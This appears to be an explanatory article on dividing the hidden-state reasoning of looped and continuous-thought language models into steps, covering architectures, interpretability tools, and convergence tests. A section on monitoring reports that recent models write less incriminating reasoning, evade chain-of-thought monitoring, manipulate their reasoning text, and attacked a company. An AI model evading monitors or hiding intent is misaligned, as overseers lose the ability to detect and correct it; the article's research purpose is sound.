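# Dividing the hidden-state reasoning of AI models into steps

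## Models that reason in hidden states, and why steps are wanted

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that an AI model carries out in vectors of numbers, without writing the intermediate work as text. Most reasoning models write out their work before they answer, in a chain of thought that contains calculations, guesses and corrections. A reader can split this text into steps at its sentences or line breaks. A model that reasons latently produces a trajectory, which is an ordered series of vectors with no punctuation. To divide a trajectory into comparable steps, a researcher has to decide where one piece of computation ends and the next begins, and it is an open question whether such boundaries exist.

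### From hidden state to written word

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector (the token's embedding) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer draws in information from earlier positions, an operation called attention, and then transforms the result. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state.

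Only the last hidden state at a position produces a word. In the notation of Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, h_t is the state at position t after the final layer. The model multiplies it by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and normalises the scores into probabilities:

P(next token) = softmax(W h_t)

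It then picks one token, appends it to the text, and starts again from that token's embedding at the bottom of the stack. Take a small problem: a shop has 3 boxes of 4 pens and sells 5 pens, so how many remain? With a written chain of thought the computation looks roughly like this, although each equation really takes several tokens, each with its own states:

```
question → h → "3 × 4 = 12" → h → "12 − 5 = 7" → h → "7"
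```

A token carries much less information than a hidden state. Huginn, one of the models described below, has hidden states of 5,280 numbers and a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so the choice of a token carries at most 16 bits. Attention lets later positions look up earlier hidden states, but a result that first appears in the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a token. This is also why written reasoning helps so much. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that even frontier models cannot solve a complex problem in one pass through the layers, so they write down intermediate results and take them back in as input.

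### Continuous-thought models

Coconut, the system that Hao and colleagues built at Meta, skips the conversion to a word. In what they call latent mode, the model feeds h_t straight back as the next input, in the place where a token's embedding would go:

```
question → [h1] → [h2] → [h3] → "7"
```

Each bracket is a latent position. A special token after the question switches latent mode on, and another switches it off. To decide when to end latent mode, Hao and colleagues tried a trained classifier and a fixed number of latent positions. The two worked about equally well, and the researchers mostly used the fixed number because it was simpler. Because the experimenter sets the number of latent positions in these runs, it doesn't indicate how many steps the problem needed.

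Nothing in the design guarantees that h1 holds the 12 and h2 holds the 7. Training replaces written steps with latent positions stage by stage, but it rewards a latent position only for helping to predict the text that follows, not for reproducing the step it replaced. Hao and colleagues interpret their results on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require searching a graph, as evidence that one latent position can hold several candidate next steps at once. If they are right, a latent position does not correspond to a single written step.

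CODI is a later continuous-thought model with the same feedback path, plus a small learned network between each hidden state and the next input. It differs mainly in its training, which teaches one model to answer either with written reasoning or with latent reasoning. Training also moves the model's hidden state just before the answer in latent reasoning closer to its state at the same point in written reasoning.

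### Recurrent-depth language models

Recurrent-depth models loop inside the stack, before any token comes out. The best-studied public example is Huginn, a model of 3.5 billion parameters that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained on 800 billion tokens. It has three parts. A prelude P of two layers turns the input text x into vectors e. A core block R of four layers then updates a state s again and again, and a coda C of two layers turns the final state into probabilities p for the next token:

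- e = P(x)
- s_0 = random noise
- s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}), for i = 1 to r
- p = C(s_r)

```
text → prelude → e  (e enters every R)
noise s0 → R → s1 → R → s2 → … → R → s32 → coda → next token
```

The model has eight distinct layers, but with 32 loops a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Geiping and colleagues drew the number of loops at random during training, with a mean of about 32, so that whoever runs the model can choose how many to use. According to Raschka, who writes on language-model architecture, Huginn's score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, largely levels off after about eight loops, while grade-school mathematics and coding problems benefit from more.

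Huginn's recurrent depth adds hidden computation between tokens, but the model can still write a chain of thought. In the pen problem, it might loop 32 times and output "7", or it might write out both equations, looping 32 times before each token.

Ouro, from ByteDance, is a simpler version of the same idea. According to Raschka, the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro-Thinking runs a stack of 48 blocks four times, for a total of 192 block applications using only 48 blocks' weights. A learned exit gate gives a probability of stopping after each loop, but the public code runs all four loops before it selects an output.

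### Recursive puzzle solvers

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) are not language models. They are small networks, of about 27 million and 7 million parameters, that take in a whole puzzle such as a Sudoku or a maze and output the whole solution. Both keep two states. The network updates the fast state several times, then updates the slow state once, and repeats the cycle:

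```
puzzle → fast → fast → slow → fast → fast → slow → … → filled grid
```

In HRM, a separate module handles each state. TRM uses one tiny network for both. Its slow state holds the current draft of the solution, and its fast state serves as scratch space, so a researcher can decode the draft after every slow update and watch the grid change. In both models, the slow updates could also serve as boundaries between steps. However, a slow update is weak evidence that anything in the reasoning has changed, because the designers fixed the schedule of fast and slow updates in advance and it runs identically on easy and hard puzzles.

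### Fixed points and attractors

When a network applies the same update many times, the state may stop changing. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. For Huginn, it is a state s* with s* = R(e, s*). An attractor is a state, or a set of states such as a repeating cycle, that repeated updates approach from every starting state in some surrounding region.

A fixed point need not be an attractor, even when the state is a single number. The rule "halve s and add 3" has a fixed point at 6, and every loop halves the distance to it, so 6 is an attractor. The rule "double s and subtract 6" has the same fixed point, but every loop doubles the distance, so a state that starts at 6.01 moves farther and farther from 6.

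Huginn's design favours attractors. It starts from a random state and injects e at every loop, because earlier work found that these choices stabilise the recurrence and encourage it to reach the same steady state from any start. Since e enters at every loop, where the state settles can depend on the question. Geiping and colleagues also saw states that orbit instead of settling. The idea of an attractor fits continuous-thought models less well, because each latent position adds to the context that the next one attends to, so the update rule changes during the computation.

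A trajectory reaches a fixed point when further updates no longer change the state. This is the most obvious event in a trajectory, but it is not the same as the end of a reasoning step, because a model could work out two results, such as 12 and then 7, on the way to a single fixed point.

### Tools for reading a hidden state

The logit lens is one of four tools that recur in research on hidden states. It treats an intermediate state as if it were the last one, normalising it and multiplying it by the output matrix to see which tokens score highest. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* writes this for Huginn as z_i = RMSNorm(s_i) W_U, where RMSNorm rescales the state s_i and W_U is the output matrix. It also describes a "coda lens", which sends the state through Huginn's coda first. The logit lens shows which tokens the state already favours in the output layer's coordinates, but it cannot show that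 information is absent, because the middle of a network may encode the same content differently.

The tuned lens is meant to fix this with a linear correction for each layer, which researchers train so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. It shows how much of the final prediction can be recovered from an earlier layer, but not whether the model had computed the prediction by that layer or the correction completed the computation.

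A linear probe is more flexible. Researchers label a set of states with some property, for instance whether the first product in the problem is 12, and train a linear classifier to predict the label. Success shows that the property can be read from the state, but not that the model uses the property or even computed it. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a recurrent-depth model of 2.3 million parameters on a task whose input leaked information about the reward, and fitted probes at every loop. The probes separated the cases perfectly at every loop (an AUROC of 1.0, where 0.5 is chance). Probes on the model before that training and on the input embedding alone did equally well, so the information was already present before the first loop ran.

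Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects a model's answer. A researcher runs the pen problem once with 3 boxes, where the answer is 7, and once with 6, where the answer is 19, then copies a hidden state from the 3-box run into the same place in the 6-box run and lets that run continue. If the answer changes from 19 to 7, the state at that place influences the answer. Patching alone cannot show which content changed the answer, since the copied vector may carry the product 12, the original 3, or both. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the same information may be stored in a second place that the patch did not touch.

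### Why anyone wants boundaries

If a model writes out steps such as "3 × 4 = 12", a reader can check each step by itself, label it (here, as a multiplication), and find the first wrong step when the final answer is wrong. Readable steps also help make AI agents safer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, argues that reasoning in human language gives overseers a chance to look for the intent to misbehave, but grants that some misbehaviour will go undetected. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

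After several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, reading their chains of thought was one of the few ways to work out what had happened, according to a policy expert interviewed in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026).

A trajectory isn't divided into lines that someone could check. When Huginn produces a 100-token answer at 32 loops per token, its core block alone outputs 3,200 states, and nobody can say in advance which of them belong together. If researchers could reliably find segments, they could label each one, compare it with a known intermediate result such as 12, and replace it in a patching experiment. A monitor could then flag one part of a computation instead of passing or failing the whole.

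Written reasoning is an imperfect standard for comparison. Hao and colleagues cite earlier work in which models wrote one line of reasoning and reached their answers by another. A written step is a unit of explanation that may not correspond to a unit of computation, so a hidden-state trajectory need not be deficient if it lacks boundaries that match written steps. Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives three reasons: models now mix their reasoning with communication and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning text, and they are becoming much more capable without any written reasoning. The last trend makes hidden computation worth reading even in models that have no loops.

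### How widely models use latent reasoning

Most of the models above are research systems. Hao and colleagues ran their ProsQA experiments on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and Geiping and colleagues call Huginn a proof of concept. Looped language models with public weights tend to be small. Examples include Ouro and Nanbeige4.2-3B, a model from July 2026 that runs 22 blocks twice.

The likely exception is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. The technology publication The Information reported that week that Astra uses recurrent depth, and Kahn writes in Fortune that OpenAI used the method for part of the architecture. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely but notes that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it. OpenAI's chief scientist had written that the depth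 of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which Raschka points out would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. The reporting is good enough to treat Astra as a partly looped model, but not to determine which layers repeat or how often.

Astra does write a chain of thought, and OpenAI monitors it. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. Its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades monitoring even better in some tests, according to OpenAI statements quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review on the blog thezvi. It is unclear whether looping contributes to the decline. Raschka notes that the decline mostly accompanies shorter and less informative reasoning text, which could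 have other causes. The chief scientist attributes the trend to reasons unrelated to architecture, but the Russian business outlet Инк lists architectural choices among the causes in its report on an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

There is a good argument for worrying about how much computation a model can do in sequence before its next readable token, rather than about loops as such. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer network in which the data pass through layers 2 and 3 three times. The data get eight layers of processing in total, so for a monitor the network is no worse than an ordinary eight-layer one. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure this sequential computation, so that developers could disclose it. By this standard, a model whose serial depth is within a factor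 of two of GPT-4's is a modest change.

Several experts whom Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about the possibility that other companies would follow its example and loop further. Those companies have some incentive to do so, because looping can save computing power. Kahn cites savings of 50% to 90%, which looks too high as a general figure because a second pass through a block takes about as much computation as a pass through a new one. Raschka describes a September 2026 comparison of models with roughly equal compute per token, parameter count and memory for attention, in which looped models needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same quality.

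## Choosing what to record and what will count as a step

Before running a segmentation algorithm, a researcher has to decide which hidden states to record and what kind of stretch in that record will count as a step. A poor choice of either can create boundaries unrelated to the reasoning or hide boundaries that reflect it.

### The time axis

In a recurrent-depth model, each hidden state has three coordinates: a token position, a loop, and a layer within the loop. For a 100-token answer from Huginn, recording one state per loop gives 3,200 states, and recording all four layers of the core gives 12,800. A series over token positions, at a fixed loop and layer, follows the answer as the model writes it. A series over loops follows one token's prediction as it forms, and a series over layers follows the same prediction in finer detail. In continuous-thought models, the series usually runs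 over latent positions.

Recording every layer and recording once per loop can give very different pictures of the same computation. Take the rule "halve s and add 3", which settles at 6, and build it out of four layers: add 8, add 3, subtract 5, halve. Starting from 22, eight loops give 32 states:

| Loop | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | 33 | 28 | 14 |
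| 2 | 22 | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 18 | 21 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 19 | 14 | 7 |
| 5 | 15 | 18 | 13 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 14.5 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 7 | 14.25 | 17.25 | 12.25 | 6.13 |
| 8 | 14.13 | 17.13 | 12.13 | 6.06 |

The last column alone forms a smooth curve that flattens out near 6. All 32 states, read row by row, form a sawtooth that repeats every four entries. In the eighth loop the state still moves by 8, 3, −5 and about −6, although the loop's four states are almost the same as those in the seventh. An algorithm that looks for sudden moves would find one at the start of every loop, whatever the input, because the first layer adds 8.

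This problem appeared in the experiments on Huginn in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*. On simple arithmetic questions, the rank the logit lens gives to the model's final token jumps at the fourth layer of every loop, so the paper's later plots show only one layer per loop.

### Each layer settles in its own place

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, explain where such a sawtooth comes from. Suppose that a loop of k layers, B₁ to B_k, has reached a fixed point X:

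X = B_k(… B₂(B₁(X)))

Let Y = B₁(X) be the state after the first layer. Applying B₁ to both sides gives

Y = B₁(B_k(… B₂(Y)))

So Y also returns to itself after one full loop, and the same argument applies to every other layer. Each layer therefore has its own fixed point, and these can differ. In the example above they are 14, 17, 12 and 6. The state can repeat this cycle forever while each layer's output stays the same from one loop to the next.

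To see whether real models do this, Blayney and colleagues ran four of them for 128 loops on grade-school mathematics problems. They measured how far each layer's state in earlier loops was from its state at the 128th loop. The four included a version of Meta's Llama that other researchers had retrofitted with a loop, and Parcae, a looped model designed for stability.

| Model | Layers per loop | Typical loops in training | Behaviour over 128 loops |
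| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huginn | 4 | 32 | Settles quickly |
| Retrofitted Llama (1B) | 6 | 32 | Settles quickly |
| Parcae (770M) | 6 | 8 | Settles quickly |
| Ouro (1.4B) | 24 | 4 | Keeps drifting |

Ouro's result needs careful interpretation because it comes from running 128 loops, and the model was trained with only four. Its changes from one loop to the next become small, but they keep adding up. Each layer still attends to the text in much the same way throughout the first eight loops.

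The kind of processing also repeats. In ordinary language models, early layers tend to mix information across tokens, middle layers build representations useful for classification, and late layers sharpen the next-token prediction. Blayney and colleagues found that looped models tend to go through a whole sequence of stages in every loop. They scored how evenly each layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens, then correlated each loop's layer-by-layer scores with those of a comparable model without loops. The average correlation was 0.89 for retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae and 0.47 for Ouro. It was −0.24 for Huginn, whose loops repeat a different pattern.

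Settling seems to keep the stages in place. The researchers trained small Parcae-style models in which a number sets how much of the old state carries over into the next loop. The stages stayed nearly the same far beyond the number of loops used in training when this number was 0.25, but drifted when it was 1.

A layer-by-layer record of Ouro can be misleading. In the model's later loops, the accuracy of the logit lens falls over the early layers and then recovers, because these layers convert an almost finished prediction back into a form that the middle layers can process. In a layer-by-layer plot, the model would seem to reach an answer, drop it and return to it. The larger Ouro, with 2.6 billion parameters, has 48 layers, which its developers made by duplicating a stack of 24. Each half goes through the full sequence of stages, so four loops contain eight repetitions of that sequence.

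None of this is specific to reasoning. The mathematics texts in the attention experiments already included worked solutions, and the attention patterns looked much the same on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag. The researchers' own illustration of a cycle comes from a randomly initialised model, so a network can trace one without any training. Boundaries between layers are therefore easy to mistake for reasoning steps, and the simplest protection is to compare each layer only with itself. For Huginn, that means recording the same layer in every loop and repeating the analysis at a second layer. This can miss a result that one layer writes and another uses up within the same loop.

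Recording one state per loop gives only four points for Ouro, too few to segment. A researcher could instead keep all the layers and subtract each layer's average state over many questions, separately for each loop. This removes the sawtooth, but it also removes any real step that happens at the same place on every question.

### Scaling, projection and pooling

Cosine similarity, a common way to compare two states, depends only on their directions. Suppose a state moves from (1, 1) to (2, 1), then to (3, 1), and continues in the same way. Every move has length 1, but the cosine similarity between neighbouring states rises from 0.95 at the first move to 0.99996 at the tenth, so the state appears to have settled. Blayney and colleagues saw this in untrained networks that normalised only the input to each layer and did not re-inject the question at every loop. The state grew without limit,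 but appeared to converge when measured by cosine similarity. Dividing each change by the length of the state has the same weakness. The problem is smaller for Huginn, which normalises the state itself at every layer, but for other models raw distances and lengths are worth reporting as well.

Nobody can plot a state with thousands of dimensions, so researchers project trajectories onto a few dimensions, often with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. PCA can produce smooth, suggestive curves from pure noise. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) derives that the k-th component of a random walk of n moves follows a cosine in time t:

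x_k(t) ∝ cos(πkt/n)

A simulated walk of 1,000 moves in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely. If θ = πt/n, the first component is proportional to cos θ and the second to cos 2θ, which equals 2cos²θ − 1. Plotted against each other, they form a parabola with its turning point exactly halfway through the walk. Nothing in the walk changed at that point, although the curve could be mistaken for a computation that changed course once.

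*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) accordingly treats turning points in such plots as meaningful only when independent evidence supports them. Neuroscientists have met a related problem with "phantom oscillations", which PCA can produce from noise, smoothness over time, or small shifts between observations, according to work by Shinn summarised in *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024). Dyer and Kording's commentary on Shinn's work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), warns that dimension reduction picks out particular statistical features of the data, which may not support the most intuitive explanation.

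It is safer to segment the full states and use projections only for plots, as Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026) do for CODI and Coconut in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*. If a segmentation model needs fewer dimensions, the boundaries should at least stay in place when the number of components changes. The choice of data for the projection also matters. Geiping and colleagues computed PCA over all the tokens in a sequence together, which puts every token on the same axes, but the components can then capture differences between tokens and miss how any single token's state moves.

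Tokens in the same sequence can also settle at different loops. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, measured when each token's state in Huginn stops changing by 2% or more per loop. Later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones, and the rank correlation between a token's position and the loop at which it settled was only 0.14. If many tokens each change abruptly but at different loops, their average changes gradually and the boundaries disappear. Joining the tokens' states end to end would instead add a false boundary at every new token, because Huginn starts each token from fresh random noise.

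I would segment each token separately and then look for boundaries that coincide. Because each token attends to the ones before it, 50 tokens that change together are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. Hand-picked tokens are even weaker evidence, because they may be unusual. Geiping and colleagues plotted tokens whose states orbit, but Blayney and colleagues estimate that only about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens fail to settle at a fixed point, or 0.14% with the long system prompt used for the original plots. The exact figures depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues set by eye.

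### Four definitions of a step

Once the series is fixed, "step" can still mean at least four things:

- An architectural unit is one loop or one latent position.
- A dynamical unit is a stretch in which the state moves in a similar way, for instance at a steady speed or in a steady direction.
- A content unit is the interval in which one intermediate result is readable from the state.
- A causal unit is a stretch whose replacement changes one later result.

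Researchers often adopt the architectural definition without arguing for it. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025), for example, describes each latent vector as representing an intermediate reasoning step. This makes steps easy to count, but the count is often just a setting the designer chose.

A two-step arithmetic problem shows how far the definitions can diverge. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a small CODI model with six latent positions on problems that take three inputs. The model has to multiply the first two inputs and add 1, then multiply the result by the third input and add 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 3, 4 and 5, the first step gives 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The second gives 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which leaves 16. A written solution has two steps, but the latent trajectory divides differently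 under each definition:

| Definition | Units |
| --- | --- |
| Architectural | Six, one per latent position |
| Dynamical | One if judged by the size of each move, or a new one at every move if judged by direction |
| Content | One, which holds the 13 and covers all six positions |
| Causal | One, which covers the start of the trajectory, with an end that depends on the test |

The dynamical row comes from a different CODI model because Liang and Pan did not measure movement. Duraipandian and colleagues measured it in a 124-million-parameter model on grade-school word problems, also with six latent positions. For states z₁ to z₆, they computed the length of each move, ‖z_{t+1} − z_t‖, and the cosine between each move and the one before it. The moves were roughly equal in length, which suggests a single segment. But successive moves tended to point in opposing directions, which would put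 a boundary at every position. These reversals are weak evidence of structure. Each state is the end of one move and the start of the next, so even six unrelated random vectors would give an average cosine of about −0.5.

For the content row, Liang and Pan applied the logit lens and found the first result (13 in the example) at all six latent positions, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. A linear probe detected it even earlier, at the marker that opens latent reasoning. The second step has no content unit in the trajectory. The third input is not readable at any latent position, and the model combines it with the first result only when it produces the answer.

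The causal row depends on the intervention. Liang and Pan corrupted the second input and then patched in states from a clean run. A patch at the opening marker could restore every answer. A patch at the first latent position restored around 80%, one at the second restored around 70%, and patches at later positions restored none. By this test, the unit ends at the second latent position. They also let the answer position attend to only one position at a time from the latent trajectory and its opening and closing markers. Any one of the first four latent positions was enough to recover most of the accuracy, but the opening marker alone was not. The 13 probably exists in several copies. A patch at the third position fails because the answer can still draw on corrupted copies at the first two, but the third copy is good enough when it is the only one available.

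The definitions can also agree more closely. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues studied a larger CODI model on three-step problems. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 people, and then each member recruits 2 more: 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16, and 8 + 16 = 24. The 8 appears at the third of six latent positions and the 16 at the fifth. Overwriting these two positions with averaged vectors from problems with different intermediate values lowered the model's accuracy, while averaged vectors from problems with the same values did not. At the other positions, neither replacement affected accuracy. Content and causal tests identify the same two steps, although the architecture has six latent positions and the written solution has three steps. The final addition has no latent position because the training texts left that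 step out.

The content and causal definitions are the most useful for comparing hidden-state reasoning with written reasoning, because they describe what a segment contains or does. A loop or latent position is better treated as the resolution of the recording, and a change in movement as a place to look for a step boundary.

### Written steps have no agreed boundaries either

Comparing a trajectory with written steps requires dividing the text as well. Here is one way a model might write out the pen problem:

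```
The question asks how many pens remain. The shop has 3 boxes.
Each box holds 4 pens. The total is:

3 × 4 = 12.

The shop sells 5 pens, which leaves:

12 − 5 = 7.
```

This text has five sentences, four blocks separated by blank lines, and two calculations. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, list four kinds of methods for dividing such text: by token or sentence, by paragraph, by special markers the model writes as it reasons, and by asking a model to divide it. They conclude that the literature has no consensus and use blank lines, the most widely adopted choice. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) also uses blank lines but notes that such strategies have had little explicit validation.

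Models often put a blank line between an explanation and its equation, as in the pen example, so splitting at blank lines can break up a single step. In an algebra example in *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), blank lines cut what is intuitively one step into at least five pieces. *STEPWISER* instead trains a model to divide its own reasoning into chunks that each serve a single purpose. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) also uses a language model, which places the boundaries without editing the text. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) uses a method that needs less computation and accepts a blank line as a boundary only after the end of a sentence. That rule gives two steps on the pen problem.

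The choice of unit changes the results considerably. In a sample of 100 reasoning texts in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), switching from paragraphs to sentences raised the average number of units from 111.7 to 182.3 and the share of units containing only one kind of mental process from 73.2% to 89.0%.

Researchers have to choose the written unit they will compare segments with before they see the trajectory, because afterward it is too easy to find a match. They could match a trajectory with five segments to the five sentences of the pen solution, and one with two segments to its two calculations. For arithmetic, a list of intermediate results is a better target for comparison than the text, because it doesn't depend on formatting. If the model was trained to imitate written solutions, the list should include only the steps those solutions contained.

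A rule fixed in advance can still be a poor one. The preregistered study *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) committed to splitting at blank lines, with at most eight units per text. This rule excluded 0% to 14% of steps, depending on the model, whereas the original study used a different rule and excluded none. Because the rule was on record, the preregistered study could report the exclusions as a defect in its own protocol, and readers could tell that they came from the segmentation and not from the original method.

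## Detecting that a computation has settled

A convergence test checks whether further updates still change the state, the model's prediction or the way the state moves. Different tests can give different results on the same trajectory. None of them detects completion, the first moment when the correct answer can be read from the state, because the answer can be readable while the state is still changing quickly, and the state can also settle on a wrong answer.

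### Relative change of the state

The simplest test measures how far the state moved in the last loop, as a share of its length. For the state h of token t after loop r, Huang and colleagues compute

ρ_{r,t} = ‖h_t^r − h_t^{r−1}‖ / (‖h_t^{r−1}‖ + ε)

where ε = 10⁻⁸ only prevents division by zero. One small change is weak evidence, because a state can pause and then move on. They therefore define a token's convergence depth as the first loop from which ρ stays below 2% until the end of the recording. If the changes over seven loops are 40%, 12%, 1.5%, 6%, 1.8%, 1.1% and 0.9%, the convergence depth is 5, although the change first drops below 2% at loop 3. This is the measure behind the earlier finding that Huginn's tokens settle at different loops and out of order.

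This definition depends on later loops, so it works for analyzing finished recordings but not for deciding when to stop a running model. It also depends on the length of the recording. A token that counts as converged over 32 loops can stop counting as converged if the recording continues to 128.

The 2% threshold limits the size of the last move, which can be much smaller than the distance still to travel. If every change is q times the one before and all of them point the same way, the distance left is

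last change × (q + q² + q³ + …) = last change × q / (1 − q)

Suppose each change in the hidden state is q times the size of the one before, and the latest change is 2% of the state's length. If the changes keep the same direction, the state will move another 2% when q = 0.5, but 2% × 19 = 38% when q = 0.95. If the changes alternate in direction with q = 0.95, they mostly cancel out, and the state ends up only about 1% from where it is now. Because the same 2% change can leave such different amounts of movement, researchers should also report how quickly the changes shrink and the cosine between successive changes.

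Huginn shows why the rate matters. Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, found that the relative change in its state falls from 0.92 to 0.019 over 32 loops. If the change fell by the same factor each loop, it would still be about 0.14 at loop 16, but they report values below 0.03 after that loop. The changes must therefore shrink quickly at first and much more slowly later. The more slowly they shrink, the less reliable a small last change is as a sign that the state has little distance left to move. This hardly matters for next-token prediction, since Huginn's loss barely improves between 16 and 32 loops, but it matters more to someone who wants to use the final state as a reference point.

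### Change in the output distribution

Huginn's developers used a different test to decide when the model could stop looping. After each loop they decoded the state into probabilities for the next token and compared these with the probabilities from the loop before, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p_r ‖ p_{r−1}) = Σ_v p_r(v) log [p_r(v) / p_{r−1}(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. When the divergence fell below 5 × 10⁻⁴, the model output a token and started on the next one. It needed 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. Stretching or shrinking the state has little effect on the test, because the test compares predictions. The test takes more computation than comparing states, because the model has to score its whole vocabulary after every loop.

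The model's preferred answer can change even when the divergence is small. Suppose the model gives "7" a probability of 49.5% and "8" 50.5%, and one loop later the two figures have swapped. The divergence is 0.01 × log(50.5/49.5), or about 0.0002. This is below the threshold, so the model would stop at the loop in which its preferred answer changed. The test also doesn't detect computation that hasn't yet affected the output. In the pen problem, a model could use a loop to combine the 12 with the number of pens sold without changing its prediction.

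The opposite error is to keep waiting for changes that cannot affect the answer. Luo and Yu (2026) studied this on multiple-choice questions in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*. Suppose the scores for answers A, B and C are 5, 3 and 0 after one loop and 6, 4 and 4 at the end. C has gained 3 points on A, which is more than A's original lead of 2 over B, its nearest rival. A test based only on the size of the changes cannot rule out a new winner. But C started 5 points behind A, so a gain of 3 was not enough to overtake it.

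Luo and Yu compared such tests on finished runs of Huginn and Ouro-1.4B. The basic test already ignored shifts that raise or lower every score together. When they also considered which answers gained and how far behind each had been, the earliest safe stopping point came sooner by another 22.5% to 34.4% of the total loops. "Safe" here means agreement with the model's final answer, which may be wrong. The comparison used only 32 questions from each of two benchmarks. It also required knowing the final scores, so it measures how many loops a size-based test wastes but doesn't provide a stopping rule.

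### The second-order difference

Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, proposed testing whether the moves themselves have stopped changing. With Δ_k = x_{k+1} − x_k for the move in loop k, they compute

a_k = ‖Δ_k − Δ_{k−1}‖

and stop when this falls below a threshold in two consecutive loops. Requiring two guards against a single accidental dip.

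The idea came from a GPT-2-sized model that the researchers trained with three looped regions. In each region, the moves became small within 5 to 10 loops but kept changing direction. In later training checkpoints, the cosine between successive moves levelled off at about 0.5 to 0.65, and the researchers describe the path as a spiral. A test of step size alone can stop the model while the direction is still changing. In their comparison, raising the threshold from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² under the second-order rule cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds, with almost no loss of quality. The step-size rule lost quality above 10⁻³, and the KL rule kept its quality but was slower.

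The second-order test wrongly passes a state that moves steadily in a straight line. For example, a state that moves from (1, 1) to (2, 1) to (3, 1) and so on has a second-order difference of zero from the start, so it passes immediately even though it never settles.

The spiral is also a less convincing explanation of the test's success than it seems, because the second-order difference is close to the step size for the cosines that Pappone and colleagues measured. If two successive moves both have length s and the cosine between them is c, the second-order difference is s√(2 − 2c), which is between 0.84s and s for those cosines. Some of the test's advantage may come from requiring two small values in a row, which Pappone and colleagues describe only for their own rule. The evidence comes from one small model, so the second-order difference is best treated as a supplement to the step size.

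### Learned halting gates

A model can also learn when to stop. This approach goes back to adaptive computation time, a method from 2016 that charged a recurrent network a cost for each extra update during training. Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, describes Ouro's version. After loop t, a linear layer and a sigmoid function σ turn the state into a number between 0 and 1:

λ_t = σ(w · h_t + b)

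This is the probability of stopping at loop t, given that the model has not stopped earlier. The probability of having stopped by loop t is then

C_t = 1 − (1 − λ_1)(1 − λ_2) … (1 − λ_t)

and the rule picks the first loop at which C_t reaches a chosen threshold. If the first three gate values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, C rises from 0.3 to 0.65 to 0.86. A threshold of 0.6 stops at the second loop, and a threshold of 0.8 at the third.

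Ouro's developers refined the gate using the improvement in loss from one more loop. The gate therefore estimates whether another loop is worth running, and the state could still be changing substantially when the gate stops it. In practice, the released gates tend to err by stopping too late. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) compared eight models in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* and found that Ouro's gate stops 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the most likely token stops changing. In LoopUS, a looped conversion of the language model Qwen3-1.7B, the delay is 16.6 loops.

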